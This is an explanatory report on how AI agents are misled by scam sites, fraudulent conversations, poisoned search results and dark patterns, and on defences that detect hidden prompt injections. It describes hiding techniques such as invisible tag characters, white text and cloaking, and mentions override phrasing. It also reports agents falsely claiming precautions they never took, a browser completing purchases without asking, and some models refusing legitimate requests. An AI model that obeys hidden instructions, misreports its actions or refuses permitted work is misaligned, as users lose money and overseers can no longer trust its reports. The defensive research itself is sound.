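In the first test, Guardio used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop and told Comet to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs Comet refused, in others it asked the user to finish the checkout, and in at least some it filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. In the second, Guardio posed as a Wells Fargo investment manager in an email sent from a new ProtonMail address. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been online for several days. Comet listed the email as a task from the bank, opened the link and prompted the user to enter a password. The browser thus helped the attacker deceive the user, who saw a login page opened by a trusted assistant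 and never saw the suspicious address.

The third test used a fake CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Hidden text on the page described it to Comet as a special version that an AI could solve by clicking a button, and the click downloaded a harmless file. Because this attack is indirect prompt injection, the result is not evidence about ordinary fraud.

Guardio shows that these failures can happen in a product that people could install. It doesn't show how often they happen, because it doesn't say how many times it ran each test and gives no results for a genuine shop. Guardio also sells protection against online scams, and it chose which recordings to describe.

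ScamWorld has better measurements and tests more recent models. It built local copies of 363 websites that victims and authorities had reported as scams, and added 53 legitimate sites for comparison. It tested six models from different companies, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Kimi K3. An agent counted as deceived if it took the final step, such as confirming a payment. Agents were deceived in 492 of 2,262 runs (22%), with rates from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All six models completed at least 94% of the tasks on legitimate sites, so they weren't avoiding scams by refusing to shop. In Zscaler's test, 4 of 26 models paid a scam site, which is in the same range, although that site also contained hidden text.

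The fall from 67.5% to 22% may not reflect progress since GPT-4o, because ScamWorld and AgentBait differ in more than the models they tested. ScamWorld uses different pages and a different framework, and many of its scams ask for a payment, whereas an AgentBait attack could succeed if the agent only agreed to share its location. Isolating the effect of the model would require running AgentBait's 500 tasks again with current models.

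Real scams may also be harder to spot than ScamWorld's. Many show no sign of fraud until after payment, when the goods fail to arrive. The researchers thought it unfair to test an agent on evidence it couldn't see, so they made sure each site displayed a sign of the fraud before the final step. They had to add that sign to about half the sites.

The agents went ahead with 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. AgentBait reports a smaller difference, with sensitive data again the hardest thing to obtain. Developers have probably trained models to protect recognisable secrets, and a payment is harder to judge because it is often what the user requested. Deceived agents that had voiced a concern usually gave the user's request as their reason for continuing. Some treated a spending limit as approval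 for any fee below it.

The models could usually recognize the scams that had deceived them. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, they identified 97% of the scam sites and 95% of those that had deceived them. Adding one sentence to the user's request, warning that some websites may be scams, reduced deception by 24 points in the three models that received it and lowered task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points.

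### Fraud over a long conversation

Unlike a website, which makes only one attempt, a human fraudster can keep talking to the target. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents on conversations in which an attacker impersonates a relative, a colleague or an official. A language model, GPT-5.4, plays the attacker, using scripts that the researchers wrote with advice from anti-fraud specialists. It typically begins with small talk and a small request, such as $50 for parking, and works up to a larger one, such as a $3,000 deposit for surgery. The agent has simulated apps for payments, messages and passwords, and the attack succeeds if the agent loses money or leaks confidential information.

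The researchers ran each task with and without added prompt injection, and only the runs without it measure deception. On the 160 Chinese tasks, attack success rates ranged from 16.9% against GPT-6 to 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The average simulated loss per task was ¥67 for GPT-6 and ¥3,536 for Qwen3-8B. On the 160 English tasks, which excluded GPT-6, success rates ranged from 38.8% to 94.4%. The rate against GPT-5.4 was 18.1% in Chinese and 43.1% in English, while some other models resisted better in English, so results in one language poorly predict results in another.

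Low rates can also hide problems. GPT-5.4 refused 45.0% of requests in counterpart tasks where a real contact asked for something legitimate. Some models also falsely claimed to have taken precautions, such as calling the police. On the Chinese tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed 195 times to have taken an action that it hadn't.

Agents could check claims by phoning a family member or looking up an earlier message, but on average they checked only about one in seven of the claims they could have. The attacks' success rate rose sharply at the difficulty level where checking became impossible, and He and colleagues conclude that access to such checks is the main defence. That doesn't follow, because the attacker also learns much more about the victim at that level, including past transactions and medical records. Since agents seldom checked claims even when they could, the attacker's extra knowledge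 may explain more of the rise than the loss of checks does.

### Search results that mislead

An agent can also do harm by repeating false information from its sources to the user, even if it never encounters a fraudster. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a program to change an agent's search results before the agent received them. They tested the agent on claims that fact-checkers had already judged and measured how often it gave a wrong verdict, excluding cases where it declined to answer.

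Without interference, the five models tested were wrong 7.9% of the time. The error rate rose to 40.2% when 1 of the 10 search results was false and to 55.8% when 3 were. Two more false results added only about two percentage points. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control most of the search results to mislead such an agent.

False passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the models most often (54.8%), followed by passages in a formal academic style (42.4%) and rumours (36.9%). This doesn't necessarily conflict with AgentBait, where authority was one of the strongest lures, because AgentBait's pages claimed to come from a bank or government, while these passages differed only in how they were written. Models may have learned to associate dry, factual prose with reliable sources.

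The researchers also built traps from fake academic papers that cite one another in a loop. GPT-4o entered them in 94.6% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. Llama 3 70B had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but it hardly used its tools. It followed the citations far enough for a fair test in only 8 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of them. All five models tested date from 2024, and the agents had no second source to consult, whereas a user's own agent often would have one.

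Repetition alone may matter less. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) compared agents that saw a claim from several publishers, all drawing on one source, with agents that saw it from a single publisher. The first group wrongly treated the claim as verified in 78.3% of cases and the second in 75.0%, a difference too small to establish an effect. The comparison used one small model that accepted most unsupported claims anyway, which left little room for extra publishers to raise the rate.

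### People and agents on the same pages

Most direct comparisons between agents and people come from research on dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they didn't intend. A common example is a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order. The websites that use dark patterns often belong to genuine businesses, but fraudsters use several of the same techniques, such as false urgency and invented popularity.

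Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, found that agents did much worse than people. On 600 purpose-built tasks, dark patterns worked on people 31.0% of the time and on six agents between 59.6% and 78.5%. On 100 tasks from copies of real websites, the figures were 33.4% for people and 55.0% to 71.4% for agents. When the researchers removed the dark patterns from the purpose-built pages, no agent or person took the unwanted action, so the patterns were the cause. The gap depended on the technique:

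| Dark pattern, purpose-built tasks | Worked on people | Worked on agents |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof (claims about what others chose) | 17.7% | 60.0–94.1% |
| Urgency (countdowns, limited stock) | 22.7% | 50.0–87.5% |
| Misdirection (misleading buttons or wording) | 23.3% | 47.4–65.6% |
| Forced action (unnecessary sign-ups) | 33.8% | 45.5–72.2% |
| Obstruction (barriers to the choice a user wants) | 44.0% | 85.7–100% |
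| Sneaking (items or fees added quietly) | 54.5% | 50.0–86.2% |

Part of this gap may come from how the researchers tuned the purpose-built tasks. They had an agent attempt each one and used the result to make the dark pattern harder to avoid. They did only one round of this, and didn't do it with people. This tuning can't explain the gap on copies of real websites, although an AI agent also helped find those examples.

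Two other studies found much smaller differences between agents and people. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) inserted dark patterns into live shopping and travel sites and tested five agents and 29 people. Most of the people didn't notice that the pages had been altered. Both groups avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided fake social proof and attempts to shame them more than 85% of the time.

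*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six agents and 22 people on 16 deceptive pages. Each person worked alone on half the pages, so about 11 people attempted each one. No agent or person fell for false urgency or shaming. The deceptions people avoided least often were hidden information (20.0% avoided it), forced disclosure of data (25.0%) and bad default settings (33.3%). The agents built on general-purpose models also failed on these, with few exceptions.

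GPT-4o fell for social proof 90.0% of the time in DECEPTICON but avoided it in the test by Tang and colleagues, so the choice of models doesn't explain the disagreement. Tang and colleagues' records of the agents' reasoning suggest one explanation. Agents often avoided a manipulation without noticing it, because they picked the first suitable item or the cheapest. An agent that picks the first suitable item appears to resist a "bestseller" label if it is on the third item and to fall for it if it is on the first. Tang and colleagues used only one page per technique, so their test can't distinguish this kind of luck from resistance.

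People did better at correcting a mistake they could see. When a shop quietly added an extra item to the basket, 70.0% of people noticed and dealt with it. All four agents built on general-purpose models failed. One, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, noted the duplicate but still went on to the checkout. Tang and colleagues conclude that people fail through habit and quick reading, whereas agents fail because they put finishing the task first.

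Agents did better where their makers had programmed them to stop. On the pages with bad defaults, trick questions, forced disclosure and hidden information, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's computer-use agent both paused to ask the user, while most people working alone went ahead. A pause protects the user only if the user then decides correctly. When participants supervised recordings of Operator on the same four pages, they avoided the trick question 81.8% of the time but the hidden information only 33.3% of the time.

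The main tests of outright fraud still don't compare agents with people. AgentBait and SEA report results for agents only, and ScamWorld lists the lack of a human baseline among its limitations. Statistics on real victims can't replace this comparison, because they count people who encountered scams in everyday life, without a fixed task or a known number of attempts.

A fair test would give people and agents the same page and goal, and the same chance to check a claim or leave. It would also need to give people something to lose. Participants in the study by Tang and colleagues entered fictional personal details, and they might have been more careful with their real ones. Agents seem to behave much the same whether or not the stakes are real, since telling ScamWorld's agents that their payments were real and irreversible changed the deception rate by one point. Experiments with invented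 data may therefore make people look more careless than they are, while giving a roughly accurate picture of agents.

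## Comparing what a person sees with what the machine reads

A defender can compare two views of the invoice email. The rendered view is what the employee sees on her screen, and the raw view is the underlying text and code, including the hidden line. Comparing them reveals the line without the defender having to judge what it means. Rewording the line doesn't help the attacker, because it still appears only in the raw view.

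Such a comparison would reveal most of the planted instructions that researchers have found on web pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* classified 87% of its 15,387 injections as invisible to people. About 70% were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments, metadata and the headers that a server sends ahead of a page. The rest were in ordinary page elements. Many of these had gone by the time the researchers loaded the live pages, but of those that remained, 2,703 were invisible and 236 were visible. The invisible share may be slightly too high, because the researchers counted text as hidden if its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the minimum that accessibility guidelines recommend. Many people can read text with somewhat lower contrast.

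The two views can differ in several ways, all of which have harmless uses:

| Source of difference | How it works | Harmless uses |
|---|---|---|
| Styled-invisible text | Style rules make text tiny, transparent or the colour of the background, or move it off the screen | Separate phone and desktop layouts in one email |
| Comments | The browser ignores notes in the page's code | Developers' explanations |
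| Metadata | Fields describe a page or message without appearing in it | Link previews, search listings |
| Encoded text | The file stores text in a code such as Base64, or uses a font that draws different letters from the stored ones | Attachments, embedded images |
| Invisible Unicode characters | Most fonts draw nothing for them | Some emoji, letter joining in Indic scripts |
| Cloaking | A server sends different pages to different visitors | Language and device versions |

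Attackers also use these methods to pad messages with harmless text, as in the cloud-storage scam described earlier. Security researchers call this text salting.

### The inspection in six steps

The defender parses the content, normalises its characters and renders it. They then extract the visible text, compare it with the raw text and act on any difference.

Parsing means splitting a message into its parts and reading every one. Cisco's security research group, Talos, has found hidden filler in email bodies, attachments, headers and the preview line that an inbox shows after the subject. Images can carry hidden text too. Microsoft (2025) found a phishing campaign that used the SVG image format, and explained that the format allows invisible elements and encoded attributes. The defender therefore needs a parser for each format. None of these parsers can read a password-protected attachment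 unless the scanner finds the password in the message and tries it.

Converting everything to plain text discards the evidence that some of the text was hidden. In an experiment in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, 13 models summarised web pages containing 100 of the injections. They obeyed the injection in 3.9% of runs when given plain text and in 1.1% when given a structured snapshot of the rendered page. The rate was 0.2% with the raw server response, but about a quarter of those runs ended in an error because the page was too long for the model.

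PDFs raise the same problem. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page documents, including invoices, and planted hidden instructions in a third of them. PromptGuard, a ready-made classifier that received only the extracted text, caught 25.2% of the injected files in the test set. A detector that also used the PDF's drawing commands, such as off-page coordinates and white text, caught 99.8% (971 of 973). The gap exaggerates the value of the drawing commands, because the researchers trained their detector on files from the same generator. Models that used only the drawing commands did poorly, and the researchers don't report how their detector performs on the cleaned text alone.

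Normalisation converts the content to a standard form, for instance by removing invisible characters, but the defender has to decide which ones to remove. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes a test of 235 control and format characters in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Of these, 130 left no visible trace, although some may show up in other programs. Graves (2026) warns in *Reverse CAPTCHA* that removing every zero-width character would damage Indic scripts and combined emoji. He recommends targeting the patterns attackers use, which means someone has to keep the list of patterns up to date.

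Invisible characters rarely control a model on their own. Graves used them to hide instructions in trivia questions, telling the model to give a wrong answer. The five models tested have since been replaced by newer ones. Without a hint about the encoding or a tool for running code, they followed the hidden instruction at most 1.1% of the time. With the tool but no hint, the rate was between 0% and 11%. With both, the most susceptible combinations reached 98% to 100%, but the hint was in the system prompt, which an attacker who can only send an email can't edit. Removing the characters is still worthwhile because it takes almost no computing time.

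The defender then renders the content in an isolated browser or mail program. Each rendering shows only one device's layout, so email text meant for phones may look hidden in a desktop rendering. Rendering for several devices solves this but takes longer. Loading remote images can also reveal to the sender that someone opened the message.

To extract the visible text, the defender can check style rules for known tricks or use optical character recognition (OCR), which reads text from a picture. Checking style rules is faster but requires a separate check for each trick, while OCR works however the attacker hid the text. In *PhantomLint*, Murray (2025) tested an OCR-based tool on 26 synthetic documents that used nine hiding methods, and the tool detected the hidden text in all of them. It took an average of 44 seconds on a set of mostly short documents and 68 seconds on academic papers. At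 44 seconds each, the 10,000 weekly emails of the company in the earlier example would take Murray's 2021 laptop about five days. OCR can also read text that people can't see, such as almost-white text on a white background, so Murray blurs low-contrast areas first.

For the comparison, Murray's tool looks for phrases that resemble common instructions to a language model. When it finds one, it takes a picture of the smallest part of the page that contains that block of text, reads the picture with OCR and computes the difference:

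Δ = words in the raw text that are missing from the OCR text.

It raises an alarm if the suspicious phrase overlaps with Δ. The picture has to be small because the same words might be visible elsewhere on the page, as in an article about prompt injection. Limiting OCR to suspicious passages also saves time.

The tool detected hidden instructions in all 113 real documents that contained them. But Murray found many of those documents by searching Google for phrases like the ones the tool looks for, so the result is weak evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar wording. He also ran the tool on 3,257 papers accepted by the machine-learning conference ICML, whose organisers had reported hidden prompts in accepted papers. The tool raised three alarms, all false. Researchers may have removed their prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed them.

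The last step is to remove the difference, flag it or block the message. Removal works even if nobody recognises the hidden text as an attack, and Cisco Talos considers it more important than detection. But it can also delete useful content, such as picture descriptions for blind readers. Murray's tool may identify only part of a hidden instruction, so deleting what it finds could leave the rest in place. Giving the AI system only the text that OCR found is safer, although this passes on any OCR errors. Flagging preserves the evidence, but someone has to review it. Blocking can stop genuine mail, so it suits only differences that hardly ever occur in legitimate messages.

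### The invoice email under inspection

Suppose the attacker writes the hidden line in white on a white background. The parser finds it in the email's HTML, and normalisation doesn't change it because it uses ordinary letters. The line is invisible in the rendered image, so OCR returns only the supplier's name, the amount and the request to change accounts. Comparing the parser's text with the OCR text isolates the sentence that tells the assistant to call the change urgent.

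The software can now give the assistant only the visible text, so the summary will no longer include the attacker's claim of urgency. But the request to change accounts is still there, and silently deleting the hidden line would remove the best evidence that the sender is hostile. The software should therefore warn the employee or hold the email for the security team. Blocking the email would also be reasonable, because a supplier has no good reason to hide instructions to an AI assistant in an invoice.

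### Microsoft's search for hidden instructions

Microsoft accidentally found one of the largest known campaigns involving invisible characters while looking for emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants. Its researchers searched for Unicode tag characters, which include an invisible copy of the ordinary letters, digits and punctuation marks. These characters were originally meant for labelling the language of a text, a use that is now largely obsolete. Security researchers had made them well known as a way to hide messages that a model can read, a technique called "ASCII smuggling".

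The first version of the search rule flagged every email containing a tag character. It caught legitimate messages with the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, because each flag contains a short code spelled in tag characters. After the researchers excluded these flags, the remaining matches came mostly from email-security gateways, mailbox providers and people testing or forwarding examples.

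On 8 February 2026 the rule matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched over 1.3 million, and the daily count peaked at 2.37 million on 26 February. The messages that the researchers sampled were offers of business loans and credit lines, with no instructions for an AI system. The sender had inserted a single invisible character into words such as "funding". A person still reads the word normally, but a filter searching for that exact sequence of letters won't find it. A machine-learning classifier may also split the altered word into fragments that were rare in its training data.

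About 96% of the flagged volume came from finance-themed domains, with 148 of them on the first day. Their names were built from a few words such as "capital" and "boost". Most of the emails were sent through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform, which made them look more like ordinary marketing. The volume dropped steeply every weekend, as is typical of scheduled bulk sending. Flagged volume fell sharply after 15 May, but the campaign had begun before the sender adopted tag characters and continued without them.

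Layers of Microsoft's filter that didn't depend on the tag characters flagged over 99% of the messages, so catching most of this campaign didn't require normalisation. Those layers used the reputations of senders, links and network addresses, along with authentication checks and classifiers. If they missed just under 1% on 9 February, up to 13,000 messages got past them that day. Microsoft doesn't say how many reached an inbox. It also doesn't compare these emails with versions without the invisible characters, so it's unclear whether the trick helped the sender.

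ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that its moderation system gives a message the same verdict with or without invisible characters, and treats heavy use of the characters as suspicious. That doesn't explain how so many of these emails got through, since an email that passes moderation in its plain form would also pass with the characters.

Tag characters are so rare in legitimate mail that they made the campaign easy to spot. Microsoft advises defenders to treat them as a warning sign and to strip them before searching for words.

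### Hidden filler in a million emails

Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports over one million phishing emails since April that were "salted" with hidden text. The emails offered rewards, points and gift cards. Their hidden text consisted of stories and project notes with words such as "puppy" and "book", so that words like "rewards" and "expires" made up a smaller share of the whole. The attackers combined several hiding methods in case a security tool undid one of them. Attackers can also use generative AI to write different filler for every email, which makes the filler hard to recognise by its wording.

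Barracuda doesn't say how many emails it scanned or how many of the million got past a filter. The technique may be rare relative to all email. Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* reports that hidden-text attacks on AI filters made up less than 1% of the traffic Sublime Security saw.

Cisco Talos showed that hidden filler text can mislead a model without giving it any instructions. Its researchers gave GPT-4o mini the full source code of a phishing email that imitated Outlook, and the model rated the email's intent as neutral. A little hidden text changed the rating to positive. In another test on the same email, hidden text led the model to classify the email as an attempt to schedule a meeting instead of a request for action. The demonstration used one email and a small 2024 model.

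Murray's tool would probably ignore hidden filler such as a story about a puppy, because it doesn't resemble an instruction to a model. A filter that receives only the visible text isn't affected by any hidden filler.

### Harmless text that looks suspicious

Legitimate marketing emails also often contain hidden elements, such as invisible tracking images and a second layout for another screen size. Over about a month in 2025, Cisco Talos found that style rules that can hide content were far more common in spam than in legitimate mail, but its sample came from emails that customers had reclassified, so the proportions in ordinary mail may be different. A rule that flags every hidden element would still flag many newsletters. Comparing the words a person sees with those the machine reads should produce fewer false alarms, because a second layout mostly repeats the text of the first and a tracking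 image contains no words.

Some people hide messages to AI systems for defensible reasons. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) describes using tag characters in assignment briefs so that instructors can detect students who paste the brief into a language model. A scanner would correctly report a hidden message, even though the message isn't an attack on the students' computers.

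OCR errors cause further false alarms. Two of the three false alarms in Murray's test came from misread non-English letters, and the third came from a passage in very small print. At his false-positive rate of 0.092%, the company would get about nine false alarms a week, roughly as many as the ten real attacks. He measured that rate on academic papers, though, and it could be much higher for marketing emails.

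In the PDF experiment, the detector wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless files, or 4%, but the rate seems to have varied with the type of file. Half of the harmless files were clean originals and half were altered copies designed to expose detectors that merely recognise signs of alteration. Thienpreecha and Subramanian's accuracy figures imply that nearly all the false alarms were among the altered copies, where the rate was about 8%.

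### Pages that change for a scanner

Comparing the two views of a web page doesn't help if the scanner never receives the page that the victim will see. Athena StealthRoute, a service that rents out phishing tools, sends security scanners to a harmless page and intended victims to the malicious one. Infosecurity Magazine reports that customers can order AI-generated decoy content through an option called "White Page". The security company Abnormal AI found about 89,700 messages with the service's distinctive link pattern, sent to around 2,280 organisations in the six months to 9 October 2026. These figures don't measure how often the service fooled a scanner.

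Another service, Venom, sent executives QR codes, which people usually scan with a phone that the company's email filter doesn't protect. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Phishing Platform Used in Credential Theft Campaigns Against C-Suite Execs*, the code opened a page that checked whether the visitor was a real target. Scanners and other automated tools reached a dead end that showed nothing suspicious.

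In both cases, the rendered and raw views of the page that the scanner receives can match. The page differs between visitors, so the defender has to fetch it several times while posing as different ones, for instance a phone on a home connection and an AI agent. That takes more work, and the attacker may recognise the disguise. Abnormal AI advises treating a clean result from an automated link check as inconclusive. Inspecting the page as it loads in the person's or agent's own browser is more reliable, because that is the copy that can do harm.

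### When both views agree

An attacker can also put instructions where people could see them but probably won't notice, such as a command spelled out by the first letters of successive lines. When Thienpreecha and Subramanian left such acrostics out of the training data, their detector scored the injected file above its harmless counterpart in only 42.4% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. Faint text creates a different problem for agents that work from screenshots. If OCR and the agent can both read text that a person can't, the comparison finds no difference. Murray's blurring reduces this risk, but he didn't test it on such agents.

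The most important limitation of this comparison is that it misses lies in visible text. If the invoice email had no hidden line, the person and the machine would read the same text, and the inspection would find nothing to remove. The extracted text may still contain signs of fraud, but a person or a classifier has to judge what it says to find them.

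## Using classifiers to flag attacks in content

A classifier reads a message or page and estimates whether it is an attack. Most classifiers give a score, and the defender chooses a threshold above which the software raises an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless messages, so a true-positive rate is hard to interpret without the false-positive rate at the same threshold.

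The detectors in this section mostly look for prompt injection. They might catch the line in the invoice email that is addressed to the employee's assistant, whether or not a person can see it, but they would probably miss the false claim about the bank account.

### Rules

A rule-based detector searches for fixed patterns. The developer collects phrases from known attacks, writes each one as a regular expression (a search pattern that allows for small variations) and assigns it a severity. The software normalises the text, runs every pattern over it and combines the matches into a verdict. This is fast, and a reviewer can see which rule caused an alarm.

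In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested the rules in his own open-source tool on 8,276 attacks from three collections that he hadn't used when writing the rules. They caught 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2% of the attacks in the three collections, respectively. They caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler attacks without such keywords. On a fourth collection, they caught only about 1 attack in 60, judging by the score Munirathinam reports. The rules wrongly flagged 0.9% of 339 harmless prompts chosen because they contain words typical of attacks.

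### Trained text classifiers

To train a classifier, developers collect and label examples of attacks and harmless text, then adjust the weights of a small language model until it scores attacks high and harmless text low. The classifier splits a new message into tokens, processes them together and outputs a score. It can catch a paraphrased attack that no rule covers, because it has learned from many wordings of the same request.

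A classifier trained on attacks and harmless examples learns whatever separates the two groups, which may have little to do with attacks. If the attacks come from web forums and the harmless examples from company email, it can do well by recognising company email.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, addressed this with 38,675 pairs of web pages. The two pages in a pair are the same except that one contains an injection. Most of the injections came from pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers, several of whom work for Perplexity, used some of the pairs to train a small detector called BrowseSafe-Guard. Besides the usual penalty for a wrong classification, the training adds a penalty for each pair:

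penalty = log(1 + exp(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)))

Here f is the detector's score, x⁺ is the attacked page, x⁻ is its clean copy and m is a chosen margin. The penalty is small only if the attacked page scores well above the clean copy. Recognising the page's topic or layout doesn't lower the penalty, because both pages share them.

On HTML pages held back for testing, the detector caught 98.0% of attacks and flagged 1.35% of clean pages. On two other text versions of the same pages, it caught 92% to 94% of attacks and flagged 6% to 7% of clean ones. Screening 1,000 pages cost about $0.18 in rented computing.

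These results come from favourable conditions because the test pages belong to the same collection as the training pages. To become a candidate, a page also had to trigger an existing classifier or search pattern. It then had to receive at least four of six votes from three language models. The test therefore leaves out attacks that all of those tools miss.

### A language model as judge

A defender can also give a general-purpose language model a prompt that explains what counts as an attack, add the message or page, and have the model answer yes or no. This needs no training examples, and a large model can understand unusual wording and many languages. But it is slower, with a delay that Kale and Vishwanath (2026) put at about a second per item in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*.

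Chen and colleagues gave 16 models the same detection prompt. These are some of the results on HTML pages, with the share of attacks caught calculated from the accuracy and false-positive rates they report:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard (trained) | 98.0% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 97.6% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.9% | 25.3% |
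| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.8% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | about 11% | 1.4% |

The leading companies' models cost between $18.95 and $180.61 per 1,000 pages, at least 100 times as much as the trained detector.

A judge's error rates depend heavily on its prompt. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tried four prompts with Llama 3.1 8B. The share of indirect injections it caught ranged from 11% to 93%, and the false-positive rate from 1.4% to 18.9%. The prompt that caught 93% told the model to act as a security analyst, but it also led the model to flag 91.1% of the harmless emails in one collection. Because such a judge gives a verdict rather than a score, the defender can't move a threshold to change the balance between misses and false alarms, and has to rewrite the prompt and test it again.

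Like an agent, the judge reads the attacker's text in the same prompt as the defender's instructions, so it is vulnerable to the attack it is meant to detect. The fake Booking.com invoice included a ready-made verdict to exploit this weakness, and attackers can also exploit it with hidden filler or text that imitates a model's reasoning. If the judge has no tools, a successful attack changes only its verdict, but the agent then receives the message as if it were safe.

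Some models refuse to classify certain pages. In the test by Chen and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 refused between 25% and 30% of the pages. It wrongly flagged 6.5% of the clean HTML pages it did classify, and this rate rises to 23.6% if every refusal counts as an alarm. Treating refusals as harmless would be worse, because an attacker could get a message through by provoking a refusal.

A model may follow an injection while working as an agent even if it recognises the attack when asked to classify it. Chen and colleagues had 15 models carry out ordinary tasks on the attacked pages and used GPT-5.4 to decide whether each model followed the injection. In 74% of the cases where a model did, the same model had flagged the page when asked only to classify it. A separate check can therefore help even if it uses the same model as the agent. The similar result from ScamWorld suggests that such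 a check can also detect some lures that contain no instructions.

### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection uses a language model to detect attacks without asking it to judge the content. The defender gives the model a small task with an answer that only the defender knows, along with the suspicious content. If the model fails the task, the content has probably redirected it.

*DataSentinel* (2025) describes one version. The software generates a random secret key, seven characters long in the experiments. It tells a detection model to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows, then appends the message. The rule is:

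flag message x if k does not appear in g(s + x)

Here k is the key, s is the instruction that contains it, and g(s + x) is the detection model's output for the instruction followed by the message x. If the invoice email's hidden line makes the model write about an urgent change of bank details instead of repeating the key, the software flags the email.

The method doesn't depend on particular phrases, so it can catch injections with new wording. But the model can also fail the test for harmless reasons, such as losing track of the instruction in a long document. A message can also mislead an agent without making the model fail the test. The false bank details, for example, give the model no reason on their own to stop repeating the key.

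### Detectors that read a model's activations

Each layer of a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations or a hidden state. An activation-based detector looks for a pattern in those numbers that indicates an attack. The simplest kind is a linear probe. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) built one for agents in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*.

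They first run the model over the whole prompt, including whatever the agent's tools have returned, and stop before it generates a reply. They record the hidden state h of one layer at the last position before the reply, and put its numbers on a common scale. The probe then computes

z = w · h + b  and  p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where p is the estimated probability that the agent has read an injection. Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The agent's model computes h anyway, so the probe adds very little delay. The defender does need access to the model's internals, which limits the method to companies that run their own models. According to Kale and Vishwanath, Anthropic uses such probes on tool outputs in many of its products.

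Researchers usually grade probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Probes often score above 0.95, but Kale and Vishwanath showed that such scores can be misleading. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, office, chat and travel applications, with six open models. In the standard test, the harmless cases are other moments from the same attacked conversations. A simple classifier given only how far the conversation had progressed and how long the texts were scored between 0.91 and 0.98.

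They then compared each attack with the same point in a conversation without the injection. Probes trained in the standard way flagged a median of 80% of these clean cases, and they flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. After the researchers added clean and look-alike cases to the training data, these rates fell to 17% and 11%, and the probes still caught 96% of attacks written as plain text. In applications that weren't in the training data, the improved probes still raised few false alarms but caught only 58% of the plain-text attacks. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, likewise concluded from a study of one model that a high score on clean and attacked pages doesn't prove that a probe detects malicious content.

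False alarms matter less if the probe only decides which tool outputs go to a slower check. At the default threshold, the standard probes would send about 315,000 of every million outputs to that check, which would take 88 hours at one second each. The improved probes would send 74,000, which would take 21 hours. A stricter threshold reduced this to about 21,000 and still caught 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. It caught 82% in new applications. A simple text classifier trained on the same data did slightly better than the probe in familiar applications but caught only 38% in new ones.

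### Unfamiliar attacks

A detector on a real mail server will receive attacks and harmless messages unlike those in its training data. Fomin simulated this with 18 data sets totaling 105,000 prompts, repeatedly training a probe on all but one and testing it on the one left out. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.912 in this test, compared with 0.996 under the usual random split, where training and test prompts come from the same sources. The drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points across four models.

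Part of the reason may be that the data sets are easy to tell apart. A second classifier, using the same activations, identified which data set a prompt came from 89% of the time. Eleven of the data sets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of these was enough to label its prompts correctly. Results on individual data sets were also erratic. On one unseen set of attacks on agents, the Llama probe caught 98.9%, while a probe on the small Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

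Fomin, who built the Llama probe himself and works for the security company Zenity, also compared it with other detectors on indirect injections. At a strict threshold, the probe caught 53.1% of the injections and flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts. Prompt Guard 2, a trained classifier from Meta, caught 37.3% and flagged only 0.4%. Of two other trained classifiers, one caught only about 8% of the injections and the other flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. A Llama judge caught 7.1% and flagged 4.4%. It was a small model from 2024, the same one that caught about 11% of attacks in the BrowseSafe++ test, so its result shouldn't count against current models.

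### Long, harmless documents

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LongPIBench*, tested nine detectors on long papers, CVs, code reviews and email threads. The attacks were passages that claimed to come from somebody in authority, such as an IT administrator. The results for real email threads from the collapsed energy company Enron were poor:

| Detector | Kind | Attacks caught | Harmless threads flagged |
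|---|---|---|---|
| Original known-answer detection | Known-answer | 100% | 100% |
| DataSentinel | Known-answer | 93% | 85% |
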